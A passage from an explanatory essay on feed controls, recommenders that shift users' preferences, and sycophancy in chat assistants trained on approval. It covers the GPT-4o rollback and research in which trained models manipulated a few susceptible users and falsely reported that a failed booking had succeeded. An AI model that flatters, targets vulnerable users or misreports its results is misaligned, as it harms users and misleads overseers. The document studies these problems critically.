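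In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to tell their own feed from X's. Those who had moved one slider succeeded 73 per cent of the time, and those who had moved more than one succeeded 62 per cent. If people either recognise their feed or guess, they recognised it in about 45 and 23 per cent of trials respectively, so most people who had just designed a feed from several values couldn't reliably pick it out. Even some of the successes may not reflect the chosen values, because re-ranking brought more posts expressing values of every kind to the top, and people could have noticed that one feed was more earnest. A harder test would have asked people to tell their own feed from one built with somebody else's sliders.

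Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current rankings don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the same posts alphabetically would also give a correlation near zero. Neither experiment tested whether people preferred the re-ranked feed, and someone who moves the caring slider to the top may be describing the person they hope to be. The slider settings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with people's answers to the values questionnaire, so people seem to want something from a feed besides posts that reflect their values.

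### Teaching the system by refusing

Users who ignore the settings can still try to train the system by choosing what they click on. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much foresight this takes.

In one of the paper's examples, someone opens a music service at work. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. As an illustration, a recommendation of calm music might be worth 5 to her and one of the singer 4, but once she starts listening, she might listen to the singer for twice as long. In the model, her deliberate self (system 2) decides whether to accept a recommendation, and impulse (system 1) determines how long she then listens. The service maximises listening time. Other users do want the singer, and the service can distinguish her from them only by what she accepts.

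If she accepts every recommendation, the service has no reason to play calm music, since the singer earns it twice the listening time. She has to turn the singer down more than half of the time, and each refusal costs her 4 now in return for better recommendations later. When enough other users share her taste, the service plays calm music by default and she doesn't have to make this sacrifice. When they don't, she will make it only if she looks far enough ahead:

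critical horizon = value of what she wants ÷ (value of what she wants − value of what tempts her)

Here the critical horizon is 5 ÷ (5 − 4) = 5 recommendations. Shirali measures a person's horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each recommendation counts relative to the one before, so a horizon of 5 means that each counts 80 per cent as much. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and in the service's data she looks like a contented fan. If the singer were worth only 1 to her, the critical horizon would be 1.25, and almost anyone would refuse. The burden on users is therefore greatest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the one they want, as may be the case for much of a social media feed.

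Now add a button that lets her show disinterest at a small cost in effort, *c*. The critical horizon becomes:

[value of wanted item − (value of tempting item × ratio of listening times − *c*)] ÷ (difference in value)

The ratio of listening times is 0.5 because she listens to calm music for half as long. With *c* at 0.5, the horizon falls from 5 to 5 − (2 − 0.5) = 3.5. The button helps because it gives her a way to communicate other than refusing music she would partly enjoy. The effort of using it does not itself help. At *c* = 2 the button would be useless, so a company that hides it three menus deep removes most of its benefit.

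Better communication can't fully make up for an objective that differs from the user's. Even if pressing the button took no effort, the horizon would be 3. The service would have exact information about what she wanted, but it would still maximise listening time, so she would have to be willing to turn the singer down about half the time.

The theorem assumes an idealised user who knows what each item is worth to her, and a system with accurate information about how each type of user behaves. It also assumes that the user's deliberate self fully controls whether to start. Allcott and colleagues found that people who could describe their phone habits accurately barely took them into account when deciding what to do, so real users probably find this kind of training harder than the model suggests.

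### Evidence on use and effect

Carroll and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people rarely use ordinary controls, such as "See less often" buttons. They cite Mozilla's finding that these controls often don't work when people do use them. Mozilla tested YouTube's feedback buttons in 2022, before platforms used language models to interpret requests, so its results are a reason to doubt buttons in general but don't show how well the new tools work.

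The two findings may be connected. A person who presses "Not interested" ten times and sees no change has a good reason to stop pressing it, and low use is then weak evidence of how much control they want. Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Your Algorithm because they really want convenience, but it offers no figures. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the researchers guided people through choosing app limits, and most people kept their limits for the full twelve weeks. A company that wanted people to use its controls could offer the same guidance.

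### The European option without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer users at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. A platform can comply by offering a chronological feed, for example, and doesn't have to make it the default.

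Uptake would be a poor measure of whether Europeans are happy with engagement ranking, because a user who takes the option to avoid the posts most likely to provoke her must also give up posts suited to her interests. People may also have reasons other than privacy for choosing a chronological feed. About 24 per cent of the Americans who completed the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had already been using X's chronological feed. That is a substantial minority, but volunteers for a paid study of feeds may differ from other users, and an American figure doesn't measure uptake in Europe.

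The right to switch profiling off is valuable to people who use it, and the freedom to choose may matter in itself. But it is a limited way to improve feeds for most people. In the same experiment, people who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no measurable change in wellbeing.

### What a request can't settle

Even when users can say what they want, a company still has to decide how to rank posts for those who don't. If one user in ten writes a request that lasts three days, the other nine see posts ranked by the objective the company has chosen, and so does the tenth after the request expires.

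A request can also be as impulsive as a click. Someone who types "more celebrity break-ups" at midnight is expressing the same urge that would have made them tap the headline, and Facebook's new tools act on it within the same session. This speed helps users correct mistakes, but it removes a pause in which they might reconsider. The app limits in the phone experiment took effect the next day, which let people decide before they were tempted. A feed could also wait until the next day to act on some requests, or ask the next morning whether the user still wants what they asked for.

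When a system starts users off with a list of topics inferred from their clicks, a user who leaves the list unchanged may agree with it or may not have read it. A company that counts every unchanged topic as a stated preference would be treating its own inference as the user's opinion.

Requests are useful evidence even when few people make them. If many users who watch a lot of outrage ask for less of it, similar users who never opened the menu may want less too. But people who make requests are probably more dissatisfied than those who don't, and the company would have to allow for that.

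The company also decides how much weight to give a user's request relative to predicted engagement. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set this weight, but many people would probably leave it at the company's default.

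## Systems that change the preferences they learn from

People can use a slider or a written request to tell a system what they want today, but the feed they then see may affect what they ask for next year. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by what a system showed them. Such shifts are possible because preferences and behaviour influence each other. Franklin and colleagues cite psychological research in which people come to like something after they start doing it. A recommender can therefore raise its score by finding what people want or by changing their preferences to match what it shows.

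### Why planning ahead can reward a shift

An invented service offers two kinds of video, A and B. One viewer watches A with probability 0.6 each time the service shows it to her, and B with probability 0.3. After ten showings of B, her probability of watching it rises to 0.9, while her interest in A stays the same. Over 100 showings, always showing A yields 60 views on average. Always showing B yields 10 × 0.3 = 3 views from the first ten showings and 90 × 0.9 = 81 from the rest, for a total of 84.

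A system that looks one round ahead shows A, because 0.6 is more than 0.3. Over 20 rounds the two feeds tie at 12 views each, and over any longer period B gets more. Some companies now train recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the highest total reward. Such software can learn to show B without any concept of manipulation, because it only has to pick up the pattern that ten early showings of B lead to more views later.

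We can judge whether the viewer gained by using her chance of watching a video as a measure of how much she wants it. By her first preferences, a hundred showings of B are worth 30 and a hundred of A are worth 60, so being shown B instead of A halved the value she got. By her last preferences, B is worth 90 and A is still worth 60, so she gained. These figures would be the same whether B was opera or conspiracy theories.

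Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, for users whose preferences can change only once, and permanently. If the best possible long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

Making systems plan less far ahead would prevent some shifts but not all of them. A system that plans only one round ahead could still cause a shift by accident. If it happened to show B ten times while trying things out, B would then be the better choice even for the next round alone. Shorter planning would also encourage clickbait, which earns a click now but reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans one round ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This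 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning.

### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate how a new ranking would change users' preferences before launching it. A company's records contain the lists it showed and the items people chose, but not their preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to guess a user's current preferences from past lists and choices. A fixed formula turns each guess into a probability of choosing each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the items people chose.

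To test a new ranking, the network simulates a user's choice from the resulting list, adds that choice to the history, updates its estimate of the user's preferences, and repeats. This method assumes a formula linking preferences to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

The team then needed a baseline for the predicted shifts. The ideal baseline would be how a person's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers used two substitutes, which they call safe shifts: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. Their penalised system scores each chosen item by the user's current preferences and by both substitutes, then adds up the three scores. An item that appeals only to the user's altered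 preferences therefore earns less than one that would also have appealed to their initial preferences.

They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle, like compass bearings. The closer an item lies to a user's bearing, the more the user gets from it. The table gives the average results for short-sighted systems, which optimise only for the next choice, and planning systems, which are trained with reinforcement learning.

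| Value of chosen items, judged by | Ordinary, short-sighted | Ordinary, planning | Penalised, short-sighted | Penalised, planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary planning system got the most engagement by moving users away from where they started and gathering them in one region of the circle. There they showed interest in items to which they would at first have given a slightly negative value. The ordinary short-sighted system moved users in the same way but less far. With the penalty, the planning system kept users much closer to both substitutes.

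Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by 30 per cent. Compared with the ordinary short-sighted system, the loss is about 8 per cent. The rise in the total is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised systems to maximise that total.

A real company could not observe users' true preferences, so it would have to train and judge its system with estimates. When the researchers did this, the estimates still ranked the penalised system above the ordinary one, but they gave the ordinary one a total of 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. The method might therefore help a company choose between rankings, but it could be badly wrong if used to certify that a ranking is safe.

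The simulated users follow an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. The researchers also made users in some regions choose more predictably, so that a system would benefit from moving people there. They acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a planning system would manipulate users. Their results therefore show that the method can detect and reduce manipulation in such a setting, but not how common manipulation is on real platforms.

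A random feed is also a less neutral comparison than it sounds, because it can change preferences too. In the example of A and B, it would show B about ten times in the first twenty rounds, and the viewer would acquire the taste for B anyway. Judged by the preferences she would have under the random feed, always showing B is worth about 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.9 = 78. This brings its total to 84 + 30 + 78 = 192, against 180 for always showing A, so the penalty would not prevent the shift. If she would never have come across B without the service, the total for B falls to 84 + 30 + 30 = 144, and always showing A scores higher.

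### Choices that converge while tastes stay the same

People's recorded choices can change even if their preferences don't. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. These users choose the tenth-ranked item over the first-ranked one only if they expect it to be more than six times as valuable. A recommender that trains on their choices is therefore partly training on its own earlier rankings.

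The researchers compared four common types of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true preferences. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each chosen ten items and five are the same, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. Some overlap is desirable because similar people like similar things, so the researchers used the overlap under the ideal recommender as the benchmark.

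When the researchers trained each recommender once, overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then fell back. When they retrained it every round on all the data so far, roughly as live platforms do, all four common types of recommender raised overlap above the benchmark, and it kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users who got the least utility compared with the ideal generally made choices most like their nearest neighbour's. People with unusual tastes may be one such group, since a model that summarises everybody in a few dimensions represents them poorly.

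The simulated users' preferences don't change during the simulation, but a company that saw only their choices could easily conclude that their tastes had converged. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the data to correct for the system's influence could reduce the overlap in users' choices and increase utility.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found no such convergence among real people. In the study, 348 people made over 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts on a mock recommendation site. The order of the items, even when ChatGPT personalised it, did not significantly affect how distinctive or varied their choices were. However, everyone could see all 150 options, while a real feed leaves out almost everything. The experiment tested only the effect of ordering a list, which is one part of the loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated.

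### Evidence from real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have on preferences in practice. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) has since reported an experiment in which an Indian video platform gave a random feed to 2 million users and kept the usual ranking for another 6 million, a comparison that Carroll and colleagues could only simulate.

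Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35 per cent among people with the random feed, who also saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts (abusive political posts of the kind that attack India's Muslim minority). They became 18 per cent more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, whereas we might expect demand for these posts to fade with less exposure if exposure had created it. Users who had previously seen few toxic posts now saw more, but did not share more. In a survey of over 8,000 users, Kalra found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and could rule out one as small as five percentage points.

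Kalra concludes that tastes are largely fixed. That is a reasonable reading of one month's data, but removing a ranking doesn't show how it had already affected people. On X, the ranking's political effect persisted after people switched it off. Kalra's figures for how strongly sharing responds to exposure also come from a model in which users' preferences are fixed by assumption.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on another short-video platform, which ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform boosted these videos in the rankings of a random group of users. Late-night use unexpectedly rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

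Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed a preference rather than creating one. They say the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it collected too little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data by boosting celebrity videos, and the system then recommended more of them. They support this with evidence on what users saw afterwards, how often they watched it, and how effects differed with earlier exposure.

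An acquired taste would also raise viewing and outlast the campaign. In the example of A and B, a company could try to distinguish an acquired taste from an existing one by looking at the first ten showings. A viewer who had always liked B would watch about nine, and one who was acquiring the taste would watch about three. But even a gradual rise is ambiguous, because people sometimes need several tries to find out that they like something.

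*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that what people learn about their own tastes depends on how a seller arranges their experience. In its model, people learn most when they try one thing at a time. If a company shows someone only funny celebrity videos, neither she nor the company can tell whether she likes the celebrities or the jokes.

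None of these experiments shows a recommender shifting people's tastes because its training rewarded it for doing so. The argument that this can happen is sound, but it is based on mathematics and simulated users, and how large the effect is on any real platform is unknown.

### Which version of the user should count

Even a company that could read its users' preferences perfectly at every moment would have to choose which moment's preferences to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each. Four of the eight cover the main options.

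Satisfying people's *initial* preferences locks them into those preferences, even though it seems to remove any reason to change people. If Bob believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns about him, it will keep supplying them, and if he begins to lose interest it will try to revive it. Satisfying an initial preference can even require changing what someone prefers. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his initial preference would push him into that life and keep him there.

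Engagement ranking that plans ahead roughly optimises for *current* preferences, judging each moment by the user's preferences at that moment. This objective has the flaw shown in the A and B example. If Bob starts out as a sceptic, the first conspiracy video scores −100 points because he dislikes it, but it converts him, and every later one scores 100. The total is positive from the third video onwards.

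Using *final* preferences has some appeal, since people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also gives the system the most freedom to manipulate users, because it ignores any objections they had before their preferences changed. It makes converting Bob worthwhile after a single video. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants comes close to this objective.

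The last option is to use the preferences a person *would have had without the system*. This lets people change their minds in their own way, but someone has to work out how they would have changed, and the resulting preferences are not necessarily a better guide. This option doesn't help a teenager who would have drifted into gambling anyway. Derek's case is also a problem, since he would still have wanted to be a poet without the system.

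### When it is acceptable to change someone

Parents, teachers, novelists and friends all change what people want, and most of us are glad of it. Advertising, political campaigning and therapy do so on purpose. A rule that only recommenders must leave preferences unchanged is therefore hard to defend. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) use this argument against penalising every departure from a random feed. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. If a cookery channel got him to like them, that would count as a departure, though he would welcome it.

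The objection shows only that some shifts in preference are good. Friends can manipulate people too. A friend who recommends jazz also differs from a recommender system, because the friend usually isn't paid for each hour of listening and hasn't tested thousands of playlists to find the one that converts people fastest. Writers on the subject have proposed several tests for separating acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

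One criterion is *awareness*. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that hidden influence undermines autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. Awareness isn't enough, however. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know exactly how the manipulation works. For example, someone may understand autoplay and still watch another episode because of it. Requiring awareness may also be too demanding, since few people could say where their taste in music came from.

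Another option is to ask for *consent*. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would affect a user's preferences should ask the user before making it, much as film classifications warn viewers in advance. Users would answer based on their meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish to like mushrooms. These tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. But asking for consent requires predicting a recommendation's effects, which researchers have so far tried only on simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a system could change the meta-preferences first and then ask permission.

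*Later endorsement* is the easiest test to carry out, but also the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. Bob, now a convert, is delighted with his videos, but his approval alone can't justify the system's influence on him, because that influence produced the approval.

Carroll and colleagues' own 2024 proposal combines the earlier and later points of view. A system may influence someone only if every set of preferences they could come to have rates the result at least as highly as having no system. If the viewer in the example would have watched A without the service, always showing her B fails the test, because her first preferences rate that at 30, compared with 60 for watching A. The change in the future mushroom lover might pass, since he approves of it both before and after. The test is very strict, and if a person's possible preferences conflict enough, it rules out everything the system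 could do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

A company could apply a looser version by asking new users which interests they would like to develop, and later asking whether they are glad to have the interests they now have. It would be better to ask the second question after users have taken a few weeks' break from the feed, since people put a lower price on Facebook after a month away from it.

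## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT face a similar problem to the designers of a feed, although the assistants write their answers instead of selecting them from a pool. The developers have to express "a good answer" as a quantity that training can increase, and they usually base that quantity partly on people's approval. Approval looks like better evidence than a click, since someone who rates an answer has at least formed an opinion of it. But people often approve of being agreed with, so an assistant trained on their ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

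Chat assistants can be sycophantic about facts. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, cites a finding that language models do far worse at simple arithmetic if the user states that 1 + 1 = 956446. Assistants can also be sycophantic about the user's own conduct, where nobody can look up the right answer. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

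### How approval becomes a reward

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how OpenAI trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that can already produce text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely.

Some of the scores come from paid raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People can't rate every answer the model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The assistant then learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. Meta's video feeds use survey answers in much the same way.

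Training can magnify a small bias in the ratings, as it did with the hurried film choices that Agan and colleagues studied. If raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 per cent of the time, an assistant trained only to raise its predicted rating will flatter people nearly every time.

Developers combine several signals. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The company says the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour, just as X's weights shape its feed.

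Training on approval, like training a recommender on engagement, treats a reaction in the moment as evidence of what is good for the person. A rating is more deliberate than a pause while scrolling, and it is about the answer itself. But users typically give it within seconds, before they have acted on the advice, and they can judge only what they can see. The answer may also have changed their mind about the question, which is why Carroll and colleagues think this kind of training comes close to optimising for people's final preferences.

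How strongly ratings favour flattery is less clear than critics often suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people compared answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An assistant should usually tell users when they are right, so raters who prefer answers that do this are not rewarding sycophancy.

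### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse. Because the company made these changes together, the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

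Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

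The user trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups would tend to do well on this test whether or not its answers had improved. Meta has the same problem when it judges a video ranking by the survey question it trained the ranking on.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it could see the problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

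OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities. In the second account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even if the user trial went well. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early.

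### A few users who reward bad answers

OpenAI noticed the fault within days, perhaps partly because the model behaved this way with so many people. A model that flattered only a few users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce such a model. They took small language models already trained to behave safely and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

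In one set of conversations, users discussed personal problems with the assistant, and some of them gave high ratings to answers that encouraged a harmful wish. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from what the conversation revealed about them. It encouraged their harmful wishes and continued to give everybody else appropriate advice.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Take a hundred users, of whom ninety-eight approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement:

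| What the assistant does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Encourages the two and gives the others sound advice | 100 |

If the assistant can tell the two groups apart, training on approval favours the third row. A company that tracked only the average rating would see it rise from 98 to 100 per cent and might well call that personalisation. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either. When 2 per cent of users gave such ratings, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

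In another set of conversations, the assistant tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking failed. The user couldn't see that it had failed, and tended to give a low rating if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This tactic doesn't depend on some users being easier to influence than others, since anyone would be pleased to hear that they had a ticket.

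Williams and colleagues used simulated users and decided which of them would be susceptible and how they would rate answers. They describe one of their four types of conversation as unrealistic. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it and the model can identify them, but not that any company's assistant has learned to do this.

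### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how sycophantic answers affect people. They first asked 11 language models for advice on everyday problems. Among answers that took an explicit position, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do far more often than human advisers, who did so 39 per cent of the time. The paper describes the models' rate as 48 per cent higher, but its chart suggests that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. Most answers took no explicit position, so for a typical model the comparison covers 885 of 3,027 questions.

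The models also judged 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They sided with the person asking in 51 per cent of cases, compared with zero for the forum's users. The forum's figure is zero because the researchers included only disputes where it had found the person asking in the wrong, so any disagreement with the forum counted as siding with that person.

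Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows the estimated effects of sycophantic replies compared with critical ones, on seven-point scales:

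| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with replies in different styles | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The study measured participants' willingness to repair the conflict by whether they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. When participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who had not. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A model trained on their ratings would have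 learned to give the answers that made them less willing to apologise.

The comparison makes it hard to say how much of the effect came from flattery. According to their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from the second version persuading people they were at fault. For the live chats, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because participants often took neutral answers as support.

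### Comparisons with a neutral assistant

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral version, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral version did. Cheng and one other researcher from the earlier experiments also worked on this study. The result doesn't contradict the earlier one, because blame is a different measure from willingness to apologise, but it suggests that the harm is smaller when the alternative is a neutral assistant.

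People still favoured sycophancy in the fairer comparison. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected from an even split. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A thumbs-up does not record these reasons. OpenAI's plan to let users choose a personality would give them more control, but many might choose a sycophantic one.

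Ibrahim and colleagues also spent three weeks following 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assistant every other day. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral version did. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had registered this measure in advance as exploratory and the difference is small, but the ratings after each conversation would not have revealed it.

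Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that sycophantic advice can help. Their 1,500 participants did tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some consulted an AI model, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no AI advice. In tasks with a correct answer, the advice also made people more accurate.

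This is probably because the model's advice was flattering but also included things people hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the advice would instead push people further in the direction they were already leaning. Sycophancy still mattered, because a version instructed to be more sycophantic left the gap about as wide as it was without advice.

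Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the other studies, but those compared sycophantic assistants with neutral or critical ones, while this study compared an ordinary assistant with one about twice as biased towards the user's view. People also have less of their self-image at stake in a share-price forecast than in a quarrel with a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much validation as people like. If so, training on approval would bring flattery to the level people rate most highly and no further, though that level may still be more than is good for them.

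Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic doesn't seem to protect them. In the 2026 study *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,800 people who had been in a dispute discussed it with a sycophantic chatbot that carried a warning about sycophancy, a more general label or no label. As the title indicates, the warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

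### What OpenAI aims for and how assistants behave

OpenAI describes several aims besides approval. It says that its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, that ChatGPT should help people explore ideas and make decisions, and that the company puts significant weight on people's welfare. These aims are not equivalent. Long-term satisfaction, which OpenAI promised to weight more heavily, is still a form of approval. For example, a man who never apologised to his brother because an assistant told him he didn't need to could remain satisfied with that advice for years.

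A stated aim also affects an assistant only if something in its training or testing enforces it. OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. GPT-4o was sycophantic before that update, too. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, and they took the disputes for their first two experiments from cases where it had sided with a user whom the forum judged to be in the wrong.

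Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the one used in the experiment, and the researchers found no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models. This is somewhat reassuring about the industry's direction, but their measure concerns advice on economic decisions. An assistant could score well on it and still take the user's side in family arguments.

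### Expert raters and written principles

Developers could rely less on users' ratings and more on paid experts or written principles. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can't learn to exploit that person's weaknesses. It can still learn to exploit weaknesses that raters share. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on human ratings led models to mislead raters about factual questions and computer code.

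Williams and colleagues also tried using a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. One version of the filter followed a list of written principles. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little to prevent harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

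Expert judgement did better than users' approval in OpenAI's case, since some testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in the user trial. But we know about their doubts because the release went badly, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have disliked a model that turned out to be fine.

Even a rater whom no model could fool would have to decide what good advice is. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in Science by Shaoshuai Meng, raised questions about how to interpret the findings of Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in their response that the right human comparison depends on whether people use an assistant as an adviser, a neutral outsider or something else. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute. A close friend might have been kinder to the user, or blunter because she would have to live with the result.

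When an expert marks down a comforting answer that the user liked, she replaces the user's momentary preference with her own judgement of what the user needs. She may be right, but her expertise alone doesn't justify the decision, especially if she is applying principles written by the company that pays her. People's own views may help justify it. In a survey of 228 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, respondents said that emotional support and validation mattered much more to them from friends and family than from an AI, and that practical advice mattered about equally from both. A developer could cite this as a reason to reward useful information over praise, even though many people chose the sycophantic assistant when they tried it.

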